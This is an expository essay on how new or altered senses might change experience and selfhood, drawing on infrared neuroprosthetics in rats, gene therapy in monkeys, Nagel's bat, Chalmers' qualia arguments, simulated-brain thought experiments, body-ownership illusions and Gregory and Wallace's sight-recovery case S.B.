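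At first the rats sometimes scratched their faces when the pulses came. Later they swept their heads from side to side to find the light. They took 26 days on average to get 70% of trials right, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 93% during training. When the team turned on the infrared light but not the pulses, the accuracy of two rats fell from 69% to 8%, so they weren't seeing the light itself. Two rats also did worse when the pulse rate stayed the same at every intensity, which means they had been using the gradations.

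The whisker area still responded to whiskers. Of 76 neurons the team recorded in two trained rats, 63 responded when a puff of air moved the whiskers. Of those 63, 52 also responded to the pulses. Only one neuron responded to the pulses alone.

Thomson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the trained rats had a new sense or had learned that a certain feeling of touch meant a light was nearby. In The Brains Blog's *I can feel the light!*, Eric Thomson adds that the paper uses "perceive" to include unconscious perception. The rats' scratching suggests that the pulses felt like touch at first. *Neuroprosthetics* reports that paralysed people with electrodes in their touch cortex feel the stimulation as touch on particular parts of the body. Both findings are evidence for dominance at the start of training. The scratching later stopped, but the rats may just have got used to the feeling.

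In the 2017 follow-up study, the researchers sent the infrared signal to the visual cortex of some rats and the touch cortex of others. They now used four ports and set the target at 85%.

| Rats | Days to reach 85% correct |
|---|---|
| Visual cortex, already trained on visible lights | 1.3 |
| Touch cortex, already trained on visible lights | 3.8 |
| Visual cortex, no earlier training | 4.0 |
| Touch cortex, no earlier training | 4.3 |

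Without earlier training, rats learned at about the same rate using either area, although each group had only three rats. Thomson and colleagues suggest that training with visible lights had already directed the rats' attention to the visual cortex. Dominance would explain the result at least as well. If pulses in the visual cortex looked like a flash on one side, a rat that had learned to approach lights would approach the infrared source almost at once. The team proposes training rats on a touch task first to see whether the touch cortex then has the advantage, but both explanations predict that it would, so that result would not distinguish between them.

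In a harder task, rats had to find the one port with both a visible and an infrared light. Three rats with electrodes in the visual cortex reached 85% accuracy in under four sessions on average, and so did three with electrodes in the touch cortex. The rats could therefore combine the two signals, but those with electrodes in the visual cortex may not have experienced infrared as distinct from visible light. A rat that saw infrared as extra brightness could have solved the task by choosing the brightest port.

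The new sense didn't obviously impair touch. Four rats that used the infrared device and four controls judged the width of a gap with their whiskers, and performance changed by similar amounts in both groups. According to the paper's abstract, touch improved in some of the rats with the device, but the controls improved too, so practice is the more likely reason.

Hurley and Noë's distinction also predicts less for infrared than for vision. When signals from the eye reach the auditory cortex, deference predicts an experience like seeing. When infrared signals reach the touch cortex, dominance predicts touch, but deference predicts only that the experience won't be touch, because rats have no usual experience of infrared for it to resemble. A new area of cortex built for a new sense would have no earlier kind of experience to keep either, so the distinction would predict nothing about what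 the new sense is like.

### Predicting a fourth kind of colour signal

The effect of a new colour receptor should be easier to predict, because the receptor adds to a sense the brain already has. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues reported an experiment on adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth. They used a virus to carry the gene for a human long-wavelength pigment into some of the monkeys' cones. The monkeys later distinguished colours they had previously confused, although the researchers had not added any circuits to their brains.

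The monkeys' existing circuits may have been unusually ready for the change. *A simpler primate brain* explains that humans carry the genes for the long- and medium-wavelength pigments side by side on the X chromosome. Squirrel monkeys have only one such gene, which comes in several versions. Males have two types of cone, but a female with two different versions of the gene has three, so the species' visual system can handle a third type when it is present from birth. *Dyschromatopsia* reports that red-green colour blindness still has no effective treatment, so no human patients can describe the change. The monkeys' choices show that they became better at telling colours apart, but they may have seen either new hues or familiar hues in new places.

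Now suppose designers add a fourth cone type to a simulated human brain. One lamp gives pure yellow light, and another mixes 0.6 units of green with 1.4 units of red. With these invented but workable sensitivities, the cones respond as follows:

| Cone type | Response to one unit of green, yellow, red | Yellow lamp | Mixed lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4, 8, 4 | 8 | 8 |
| M | 6, 5, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
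| New | 3, 9, 2 | 9 | 4.6 |

The original three cone types respond identically to the two lamps, so an ordinary person could not tell the lamps apart. The new cones respond about twice as strongly to the yellow lamp. If the brain can use that difference, it will see that the lamps don't match.

The result also depends on the wiring. If designers added the new cones' output to the L pathway, the totals would be 17 and 12.6, so the lamps would no longer match. But the brain would still have only three colour signals to compare, and it would confuse a different set of lights instead of a smaller one. To gain a new dimension of colour, it needs a circuit that keeps the fourth signal separate. With $n$ separate signals, colour can vary in $n - 1$ ways apart from brightness, so the brain would go from two dimensions to three.

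Designers could predict similarities too. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the strengths of colour signal $i$ for two lights, a rough measure of how different the lights look is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

To make a real prediction, designers would have to weight each signal by how sensitive the brain is to it. With the right weights, they could predict which lights would look most alike and which paints the brain would group together.

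They still wouldn't know what the new dimension looked like. If the hues experienced at its two ends swapped places, every distance would stay the same, and so would every prediction about matching and sorting. A functionalist can reply that other connections would distinguish the two ends. For example, if ripe fruit usually lay near one end, the brain might come to find that end appetising. This may be enough to fix which hue goes where, but it doesn't tell someone with three cone types what either hue looks like.

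Familiar colours offer some guidance, since the new hues would presumably have brightness and saturation, and each would lie between others that the designers could name. Olo was easy to describe because it lay just beyond teal, but a hue on a new dimension might have no familiar colour near it along that dimension.

### Sonar and Nagel's bat

With sonar there is much less to compare the experience to. A bat calls and listens for the echo. If the echo returns after a time $t$, and $c$ is the speed of sound, the object's distance is

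$$r = \frac{ct}{2}$$

An echo that arrives 10 ms after the call comes from an object 1.7 metres away. If the object is approaching, the echo also has a higher pitch than the call. The rise is about $2vf/c$, where $v$ is the object's speed, $f$ is the call's frequency and $c$ is the speed of sound. For a 50,000 Hz call and an insect approaching at 2 metres per second, the rise is nearly 600 Hz.

To build this into a simulated brain, designers would need to add a way of producing calls, receptors for very high frequencies and neurons that respond to particular delays. They would also need a circuit that allows for the brain's own movement, since flying towards a wall also raises the pitch of its echo. The simulation would need finer time steps than the fly model. With steps of 0.1 ms, echoes from two objects whose distances differ by less than about 1.7 centimetres could arrive in the same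 step.

Designers could predict a lot of the simulated brain's behaviour from such a specification. It could avoid a glass door in the dark, but it couldn't tell a red apple from a green one of the same shape and texture. Surfaces that return similar echoes would seem similar to it. Designers could also work out how close together two posts would have to be for it to mistake them for one.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that knowledge of this kind can't tell us what it is like to be a bat. A person who imagines hanging upside down and flying after insects is only imagining what a bat's life would be like for a human. A scientific description doesn't help either, because it leaves out the bat's point of view so that anyone can understand it.

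Özkural replies that the barrier is mostly technological. He agrees that sonar is probably unlike any human sense. Like vision, it builds up a model of the surroundings, but without a two-dimensional image from the eyes. He suggests that surgeons could grow the bat's sonar circuits in a human brain and connect them to sonar equipment in the body. The person would then have the experience instead of trying to imagine it.

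Özkural's example is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans could never have a bat's experience, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what that experience is like before building the circuit. The person in the example learns what sonar is like by having it, as Nagel's argument would lead us to expect if description isn't enough. Similarly, the designers of a simulated human brain with added sonar could know every connection in advance and still have to run the simulation before anyone learned what its sonar is like.

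We also don't know whether the circuit would produce the same experience in a human brain as in a bat's. If designers sent its output to the auditory cortex of an adult's emulation, dominance suggests that the emulation would hear strange sounds. Those sounds could be useful without resembling a bat's experience, since some blind people already find their way around obstacles by listening to echoes, as Makin and Krakauer mention. If the circuit had its own area of cortex, we couldn't use dominance or deference to predict the experience.

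Özkural concedes that perhaps nobody can know exactly what a bat experiences without being one. He thinks an augmented human would, at best, know what a bat's experience is similar to. One reason is that a bat's sonar circuits work with its hunger, its fear of owls and its memory of the roost, while the human's would work with human memories and desires. Designers could copy those parts of the bat too, and the experience would probably be closer to a bat's, but less of the human would be left to compare the two.

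## Whether the simulated brain could notice and report the change

Suppose designers alter a simulated brain and then ask it whether anything feels different. Its answer comes from the same computation as everything else it says. If the alteration didn't change that computation, the brain will say that nothing has changed, even if its experience has.

A simulated brain could also report a change it didn't experience. Designers could edit only the circuits that produce speech, so that the brain described a colour it didn't see. Even sincere human reports can be badly mistaken, as when people with Anton syndrome, who are blind, insist that they can see. Marvin Minsky argued that an accurate simulation of a person would claim to be conscious, and that we would have no reason to think it was lying. Özkural finds this quite convincing but points out that experience might be physically distinct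 from the electrical signals that produce the claim. If so, the simulation could be wrong about being conscious without lying.

### Three kinds of change

Some changes alter what the brain can tell apart or do. For example, a fourth cone type with its own pathway would let it distinguish two yellow lamps that used to look identical. The brain could discover this without help if it remembered them that way, but it would also need working memory and judgement. Özkural imagines an alien who shuffles all the connections in a sleeping person's brain. He thinks the victim would probably still have some chaotic experience, but would no longer have the intelligence to describe it.

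Other changes alter the brain's internal processing but none of its responses. Suppose designers replace a loop of neurons that keeps updating its own activity with a long chain that calculates each update in a new set of neurons. The chain gives the same output as the loop for every possible input. If consciousness depends on feedback loops, as some theories hold, the brain may have lost some of its experience, but it would still give the same answers to every question about what it saw.

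A hardware change, such as a new chip or a lower clock rate, leaves every simulated voltage as it was, so the brain can't even think that something looks odd unless it would have thought so anyway.

The same edit can belong to different groups depending on the setting. Running the brain at $k$ = 10 is only a hardware change if the simulation is closed. But if the brain is watching an ordinary room, the room will seem slow, and the brain can report this.

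### Özkural's argument about texture and memory

Özkural thinks a hardware change could alter a brain's experience without the brain ever finding out. He imagines a human brain, A, and a digital copy, B, made without destroying A. As a strict physicalist, he expects B's experience to differ from A's, but only in its low-level texture. He compares copying the brain to a computer with transferring a 35 mm film to a digital format, which stores the same scenes in another medium.

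When A and B look at the same scene, both say they experience it as they always have. Özkural explains this by arguing that remembering an experience means returning the brain to a state similar to the original one. If B remembers a sunset that A once saw, it has to recreate the sunset in its own electronic states, so the memory has the new texture too. B finds that its present experience matches its memories, and it has no memory of what being A felt like.

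B would report no change even without this account of memory, because it runs the same computation. The account explains why B also wouldn't feel a mismatch that it couldn't express.

The weak step in the argument is inferring a change in experience from a physical change. If mental states are physical states, experience can't change unless something physical changes, but it doesn't follow that every physical change alters experience. Özkural says that denying any mental change after a significant physical one would be dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. But a physicalist can say that every pain is a physical event and that two different physical events can hurt in exactly the same way.

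Özkural doesn't treat every physical difference as a difference in experience. He notes that we don't usually think of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, as part of experience, because they play no direct part in thinking, and he makes the same point about a computer's power supply. He also suggests that, for a physicalist, the biological medium contributes to experience to the extent that it affects the computational states relevant to cognition. By that standard, a new chip that preserves every voltage should not change experience. Pan-experientialism would let him avoid this conclusion, since on that view the inner workings of each cell might add to the texture of experience. But the argument would then depend on a view much more controversial than physicalism.

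His account of memory doesn't depend on the weak step. If hardware does affect how experience feels, replaying old memories on new hardware is a good explanation of why nobody would notice the change.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that changing a system's hardware would not change its experience. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He holds that two systems have the same qualia if they have the same functional organisation, meaning the pattern in which their parts affect one another. This pattern must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

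Chalmers's fading qualia argument imagines neurons being gradually replaced with silicon chips. If the finished silicon brain feels nothing, then either all experience vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, which would be unlike any known law of nature, or it fades along the way. To illustrate fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is partway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red uniforms and may complain about the noise, but he sees only faded pink and hears a distant rumble. He is rational and his thinking works normally, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Joe's experience hasn't faded at all.

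Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position would know he was going blind and want to cry out, while his voice calmly described a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could produce the thought "I'm going blind," because his remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the lost neurons did.

This argument doesn't rule out a silicon brain with equally vivid but different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original saw red. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument is about that case. Suppose Mia is looking at a red apple.

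1. Assume that a silicon brain with the same organisation as Mia's would see the apple as blue.
2. Imagine replacing her brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so at least one of them must make a noticeable difference to the colour.
3. Take Mia's brain as it would be just before that step. Build a silicon version of the next tenth and install it beside the neurons it copies, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of her brain. Both circuits receive the same signals, so they stay in corresponding states.
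4. Flip the switch. The colour Mia sees changes noticeably, perhaps all the way from red to blue. Flip it back and forth, and the colours dance before her eyes.
5. The rest of her brain receives the same signals whichever circuit is connected. Mia doesn't flinch, hesitate or form the thought that anything is odd, even though she is staring at the apple.

Chalmers then assumes that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in their own experience. If so, the colour can't have changed without Mia noticing, and the silicon brain must see red as well.

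He keeps the replaced part small because swapping half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He also admits that the argument can't exclude very slight differences, such as between dark red and a slightly darker red. It therefore may not exclude Özkural's change of texture, which might be too subtle to notice.

Engineers could easily run this experiment on a simulated brain by calculating the voltages of its visual cortex on one chip, copying them to a different kind of chip between two steps of the simulation, and continuing from there. The later voltages would be the same as without the move. On Özkural's view, the texture of vision would change with every move. Chalmers's premise implies that no significant change could occur.

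Chalmers adds that rejecting his premise also raises doubts about our own experience. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. If such physical changes could alter the colours we experience without our noticing, those colours might be switching back and forth now.

### Objections to Chalmers

The most direct objection is to the premise about noticing. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) point out in *Let's Dance!* that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, Mia has to remember it as red. The three authors think recalling a sight reuses some of the circuits used for seeing. So when the silicon circuit is connected, Mia both sees a blue apple and remembers a blue one. Özkural gave much the same explanation in 2014.

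They support it with a variation in which each flip of the switch destroys Mia's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new silicon brain is in exactly the same state as one that had always been silicon. That brain would notice nothing, so the new one wouldn't either.

The objection shows that Mia could miss the change even if her reasoning was working perfectly. It doesn't show that her experience would change, and van Heuveln and colleagues don't claim that it does. Chalmers agrees that she would notice nothing, but he argues that a person's experience is unlikely to differ so completely from their judgements about it. However, our confidence that people notice large changes comes from ordinary cases, in which the brain's processing changes along with the experience. Chalmers's premise is a reasonable default, but it has the least support in the cases where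 he needs it, because nobody would report a change in experience if their processing stayed the same.

Patients who deny that they are blind seem to be counterexamples to the premise. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Ned Block's reply that Joe is impaired too, since his introspection gives the wrong results. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organisation is normal, but part of the dispute is whether normal organisation guarantees accurate introspection.

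Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers fading qualia the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen offers a way to resist it. If someone replaces the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, at some point there is no definite answer to whether the statue is still bronze, though it never becomes a statue of anyone else. Similarly, it may become less and less definite that Joe is having the original vivid experience, until he is definitely having none, without his ever seeing faded pink. He would then never be both definitely conscious and wrong about what he experiences.

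Mogensen's reply requires consciousness to have vague boundaries, which many philosophers deny. It also requires experience to depend on a pattern of activity across the whole brain. Otherwise, replacing only the neurons for vision could leave Joe blind without knowing it, while he still heard the crowd. The reply is consistent, but someone who thinks each sense produces its own experience separately can't use it.

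Chalmers acknowledges that the switching argument also can't test whether speed matters, because a circuit that ran much faster than the rest of Mia's brain would disrupt it. He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to change qualia if nothing else of this kind could. In a closed simulation, engineers could avoid this problem by changing the clock rate of the whole machine halfway through a chord. The brain could not notice the change, so if Chalmers's premise is true, the change could not have made a significant difference to how the chord sounded.

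### Matching the inside as well as the answers

Kanai and Ma's earlier theory treated two systems as equivalent if they would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. In June 2026 they proposed a stricter standard, because they now think the earlier one leaves out internal mechanisms that may matter to consciousness.

They illustrate the problem with a system that has two internal variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$, each of which is 0 or 1:

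$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is $x$. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

Three machines could produce this sequence. One is a loop that keeps overwriting two memory cells. Another is a chain with separate cells for $x$ and $y$ at every step. The last is a table that lists the correct output for each history of inputs. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them if the chain is long enough.

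Suppose an experimenter holds $y$ at 0. The loop gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The chain has no single cell for $y$. Setting only the cell for $y$'s second value to 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, so the experimenter would have to set the later cells to 0 as well. Nothing inside the table corresponds to $y$.

Kanai and Ma therefore require a machine $M$ to match a brain $B$ under internal interventions too. Let $s$ be a state of the brain and $a$ something done to it, such as showing it a light or silencing a neuron. Let $h$ give the machine's counterpart of each. In simplified form, the requirement is

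$$h\big(\text{next}_B(s, a)\big) = \text{next}_M\big(h(s), h(a)\big)$$

The standard requires that silencing a neuron in the brain and silencing its counterpart in the machine lead to corresponding states. If experience depends only on this kind of organisation, a machine that meets the standard has the same experience as the brain. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that experience depends only on this organisation.

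Their standard allows two systems to give identical reports and still differ in experience, as the loop and the chain might if feedback matters. It also implies, contrary to Özkural, that physical differences too fine to affect the relevant responses don't change experience. But Kanai and Ma leave open how detailed the description should be, so someone who thinks events within each neuron matter could accept the standard and still deny that matching the neurons' voltages is enough.

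Whether Kanai and Ma's standard guarantees the same experience after the encoder changes depends on whether the encoder counts as part of the system. If the encoder starts sending camera pictures to the touch neurons, the simulated brain itself still responds to any given pattern of touch signals as it did before. If the system is only the brain, the standard implies that its experience should be whatever the unaltered brain would have had from the same signals, at least until learning changes its connections. But if experience depends on the brain, body and surroundings together, as O'Regan and Noë's theory suggests, the encoder is part of the system. Moving a cup in front of the camera now has different effects inside the brain, so the standard no longer guarantees the same experience. An encoder whose program was rewritten but still produced the same spikes would meet the standard in both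 cases.

A change of speed raises a similar question about time. A closed simulation meets the standard at any speed if we count time in steps. Kanai and Ma say that timing must also match if it is part of the organisation that matters. If timing means wall-clock time, a faster run fails the standard. They leave the question open, and they work out the mathematics only for systems that change in discrete steps.

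### What an experimenter could test

Discrimination tests are the best place to start because they don't depend on the brain's descriptions of its experience. The experimenter shows the simulated brain pairs of lamps and asks whether they match. If guessing has a 50% chance of being right on each pair, it would produce 60 or more correct answers out of 100 only about 3% of the time. The experimenter can restore the brain to the same saved state before each new pair, so that practice can't improve its score. A higher score after the change shows that the brain can use a difference it couldn't use before. It doesn't show what that difference looks like to the brain, because a brain that experienced the hues swapped would get the same scores.

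Such tests can't reveal that designers have replaced a loop with an equivalent chain. The experimenter can detect that only by disturbing individual neurons and comparing what happens next, which is far easier in a simulation than in a living brain. The results would show whether the internal organisation had changed, but whether the experience had changed too would depend on which theory of consciousness is true.

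The experimenter can also ask the brain to compare the present with the past. If a new encoder swapped the signals for the L and M cones, a brain with normal memories would probably say that tomatoes had turned green. That report would be good evidence of a change, since the circuits the brain uses to remember tomatoes would be the same as before. If designers altered circuits that the brain uses for both seeing and remembering, its memories might shift along with its perception, and an answer of "no change" would be much weaker evidence. A brain that had used the swapped encoder from the beginning would have no earlier colours to compare with its current ones.

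To help rule out expectation, the experimenter can switch back and forth between the two encoders without telling the brain which one is running. If the brain reports a difference only when the encoder changes, it probably isn't just guessing what the experimenter wants to hear. The switches should come soon after the first change, because a brain that has adapted to the new encoder may find the old one strange.

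For a pure hardware change, switching back tells the experimenter nothing. Let "same" mean that the experience stayed the same and "different" that it didn't. After the brain reports no change, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

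The computation guarantees the report in either case, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Chalmers says there is no point in performing the switching experiment, because we know what the result will be. That is a better judgement than his claim that going through it would make him even more convinced that organisation determines qualia.

Preserved memories can help detect a change in the brain's computation. The experimenter could keep a copy of the brain from before the change, show both versions the same sunset and compare their descriptions. This might reveal details or associations that the altered brain had lost without realising it. The experimenter could also reconnect the old visual circuit while the altered brain recalled an earlier sunset, in case the new circuit was distorting the memory. But if both circuits perform the same computation, reconnecting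 the old one is equivalent to flipping Mia's switch again, and the brain will again say that nothing has changed.

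## Whether perception can change while the self stays the same

A simulated brain could report that tomatoes now looked green and still feel entirely like itself. But after a year without seeing red, or with a sense no human has had, its tastes, habits and idea of what it was good at might change. Whether it would still be the same self depends on how much of its mind these changes affected, and on which meaning of "the same self" is used.

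### Four meanings of "the self"

An earlier and a later being are numerically identical if they are one thing rather than two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes this from the everyday remark that someone has become a different person, which means that she still exists but has changed in some important way. On physical accounts, a person continues to exist as long as the same body or organism does. On psychological accounts, which are more popular, the later being must inherit the earlier one's memories, beliefs and preferences in the right way.

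A simulated brain has no organism, so the closest physical equivalent is probably the running process. Editing the brain's visual circuits doesn't end that process or erase its memories. But if designers edit a copy and leave the original running, both have the same earlier memories, and two brains can't both be the single brain that existed before. Some psychological accounts therefore add the condition that only one later being may inherit the earlier one's memories. On those accounts, an edited copy would be the original simulated brain only if nobody ran the unedited version as well.

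People who ask whether they would survive a change often care about psychological continuity. In *Personal identity*, Parfit (1971) argued that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, but a matter of degree in its nature. A person is directly connected to who she was yesterday by remembering what she did, carrying out what she intended and keeping the same character. Few direct connections may last a whole life, but overlapping chains of them still link its beginning to its end. In *On "The importance of self-identity"*, Parfit added that weak connections may justify a person in not identifying with who they were or will be, and that we could describe such a life as successive selves. On this view, a change in perception matters only through its effects on memory, intention and character.

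The self-model is the brain's representation of its own body, location, abilities and continuing identity. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) argues that the experience of being a self occurs when the brain activates a coherent model of itself as a whole, although selves don't exist as things in the world. The body and thoughts in the model feel like one's own, and the person it represents seems to stay the same over time and to be at the centre of the experienced world. Metzinger thinks the brain starts the conscious part of this model afresh on waking each morning, so the model has to be coherent but doesn't have to run continuously.

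Some philosophers also recognise a bare subject of experience. In *The Experiential Self*, Dan Zahavi argues that every experience appears differently to the person having it than to anyone else, and that this "for-me-ness" is a minimal form of selfhood. Kriegel and Zahavi favour the view that for-me-ness is part of how an experience feels, rather than only the fact that the experience occurs in someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, the view implies that every creature with experience has this basic self-consciousness.

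If that is right, no change of perception could remove the bare subject without ending experience. But this doesn't show that the subject after the edit is the same one that existed before it.

Most people seem to care about something closer to character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes studies by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols in 2014 and by Sarah Molouki and colleagues in 2020, in which people treated moral traits and personality as most central to the self. By that standard, losing colour vision needn't make someone a different person, as long as it doesn't change their character.

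### How a change in perception spreads

Let $x_t$ be the activity of the simulated brain at step $t$, $u_t$ its sensory input and $W_t$ the strengths of its connections. Then

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + G(x_t, W_t)$$

where $G$ is the learning rule. When designers change the encoder, $u$ changes at once. The activity $x$ changes a step later, first in the sensory circuits and then in every circuit they drive. The connections change only if the brain can learn. Designers could keep an edit inside the sensory circuits by blocking their output, but then the brain couldn't use the new information, talk about it or care about it. A change in perception that is any use to a brain can't stay entirely within perception.

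One way a change in perception spreads is through plasticity. Senna and colleagues studied people who had dense cataracts removed several years after birth. According to *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation*, the participants heard three successive sounds from different positions and judged how the sounds divided the space between them. They did this better before surgery than after it. Gaining sight had apparently disturbed part of their hearing, although their ability to locate a single sound soon improved.

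Traces of the old arrangement can also remain. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* describes 14 people born with dense cataracts in both eyes, who had surgery at an average age of three and a half. They had been able to see for almost 14 years on average, yet sounds still affected the earliest response of their visual cortex. The paper suggests that networks formed during early blindness survived alongside the normal visual ones.

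Changing perception could also change the self through memory. If a brain recalls a sunset partly by reusing its colour circuits, removing those circuits would take the colour out of the memory too. Silencing only the signals from the cones might leave the remembered colour intact. *Body in memory*, a 2026 review, examines how memories of past events depend on the sense of owning a body, being located in it, looking out from it and controlling it. A simulated brain with an unfamiliar body might therefore remember events differently, even if its memory circuits were unaltered.

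Emotion may also depend on signals from the body. If designers changed the encoder so that the virtual heart never seemed to race, the simulated brain might find heights less frightening, even though its fear circuits were unchanged. If it then took up climbing, an edit to one bodily signal would have changed how it lived. A change in perception can also spread through habits, because a brain that perceives different things will do different things and learn from the results.

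Designers might try to prevent all this by switching learning off, which sets $G$ to zero. Any values stored in the connections would then survive, and restoring the old encoder and a saved state would bring back exactly the old responses. But the brain would never get better at using a new sense, and it would form no lasting memories. It could remember a conversation only while some pattern of activity kept the memory going. On Parfit's account, this loss of memory would damage its continuity far more than losing colour would. It would be better to freeze only the connections responsible for character, but nobody knows which connections those are.

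### Borrowed bodies and extra limbs

Researchers can alter a healthy person's sense of their own body within minutes. In 2007 Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues gave people a headset that showed their own back, so that they seemed to be looking at themselves from a couple of metres behind. An experimenter stroked each person's back while they watched. When the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, people identified more strongly with the body in front of them. When the researchers moved them and asked them to return to where they had been standing, they tended to stop too close to where that body had appeared.

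Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke (2009), in *Keeping in Touch with One's Self*, used the same arrangement to test touch. They attached four vibrators, each paired with a light, to each participant's back. Participants had to say quickly whether each vibration was high or low on their back while trying to ignore the lights. They mislocated the vibrations towards the body they were watching. Because the judgements were quick, they are better evidence than questionnaire answers that the illusion affects perception itself.

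Researchers still disagree about what people experience during the illusion. *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body* (Pomés and Slater, 2013) describes critics' view that people who see a body from behind only recognise themselves, as they might on a security camera, without feeling that the body is where they are. This objection is weaker when the borrowed body appears where the person's own body should be. In *If I Were You* (2008), Valeria Petkova and Henrik Ehrsson put two cameras where a mannequin's eyes would be. When participants looked down, they saw the mannequin's body instead of their own, and matching touches on both bodies made it feel like theirs. The effects may also be physical, since *Full body illusion is associated with widespread skin temperature reduction* (Salomon, Lim and colleagues, 2013) reports that a full-body illusion was accompanied by cooler skin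 across much of the real body.

The borrowed body can have an unusual shape. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* describes people who accurately controlled a virtual tail by moving their hips. Others watched a virtual arm slowly lengthen while a virtual ball bounced on it, and came to feel that their own arm had grown. *Embodying an avatar with a dissimilar appearance enhances insight problem solving* reports that Andrea Stevenson Won and colleagues had people control a third virtual arm by rotating their wrists. At first, people did worse with three arms than with two, but they improved faster with three, perhaps partly because they had more room to improve.

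Controlling an arm is different from feeling that it belongs to you. Arai, Saito and colleagues (2022) point out in *Embodiment of supernumerary robotic limbs in virtual reality* that most research has examined replacing or extending body parts, and few studies have examined adding new ones.

Metzinger uses phantom limbs to show how much of the felt body is a model. One of Vilayanur Ramachandran's patients, Philip, had a phantom left arm that felt frozen in place. Ramachandran had him put his right hand beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the left hand should have been, and asked him to move both hands. In such cases the phantom typically seems to move again. The patient's self-model still includes the arm, even though the patient knows it is missing.

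The participants in these experiments kept their memories, tastes and opinions while their sense of where or what their body was shifted. The self-model can therefore change while psychological continuity is preserved, at least for a few minutes. Evidence about longer changes in perception has to come from people who lived with them.

### Living with reversed vision

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. According to *Exploring the effects of ecological activities during exposure to optical prisms*, he wore them for several hours a day over eight days while he walked around and did ordinary tasks. He could later describe the experience, which he could hardly have done if he had forgotten how things looked before.

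Researchers still argue about what changes when people adapt to altered vision. *Movement as a Somaesthetic Source of Subjectivity* retells Alva Noë's account of goggles that swapped left and right. The wearers were disoriented at first because what they saw conflicted with what they felt. After they moved around for a while, things seemed to return to their proper sides. Noë takes this as evidence for the sensorimotor theory. A more cautious explanation is that the wearers learned to reach left for things that still looked to be on the right. They would reach correctly in either case, and after enough practice they might also start calling that side "left".

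If designers swapped left and right in the encoder, a simulated brain that could learn would probably learn to reach correctly again, whichever explanation is true. With learning switched off, it would keep reaching in the wrong direction.

### Gaining sight in adulthood

*Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) is the best-known account of a life altered by a new sense. Its subject, called S.B., lost effective sight in both eyes at about ten months old and received corneal grafts at 52.

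When Gregory and Wallace visited S.B. at home six months later, he could recognise friends from at least 15 feet away and cross roads with some confidence. He used a new circular saw with what they called "frightening confidence". But he would still walk around a lamp post, study it from another side and wonder why it looked different and yet the same. His recovery was similar to that of another patient, M.M., who lost his sight at three and had a stem-cell transplant in one eye at 46. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* reports that both men saw colours and simple shapes well but struggled with faces, everyday objects and depth. M.M. still had limited vision seven years after his operation.

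After gaining sight, S.B. kept many of the habits of a blind man. He sometimes didn't bother to turn on the lights in the evening, and he could still find his way by the echoes of his footsteps, which let him detect houses and doors.

His character seemed to change much more. Before the operation, people knew him as cheerful and rather dominant. He went on long cycle rides with a friend's hand on his shoulder, and he was proud of what he could build. Afterwards he was dispirited, found the world drab and disliked the blemishes he kept noticing. Gregory and Wallace quote a letter in which his wife wrote that his faith and patience had gone. They thought his crisis began when he left hospital and lasted until his death in August 1960.

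New visual sensations don't seem to have caused all of this directly. While S.B. was blind, people admired how much he did in spite of it. Once he could see, he was a labourer who could read only a few words. His workmates teased him for it, and the same abilities now seemed paltry to him. His wife also mentioned months of severe pain and cruel treatment earlier in life, so we can't attribute his decline to the operation alone. But the surgeon operated only on his eyes, and S.B.'s idea of his own worth changed along with his sight.

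He wasn't the first patient to react like this. Gregory and Wallace quote an eye surgeon named Beer, who practised around 1800 and saw newly sighted patients quickly lose their serenity and begin to avoid company. Beer suspected that injured pride was part of the cause, because the patients suddenly found themselves behind others their age in the simplest matters.

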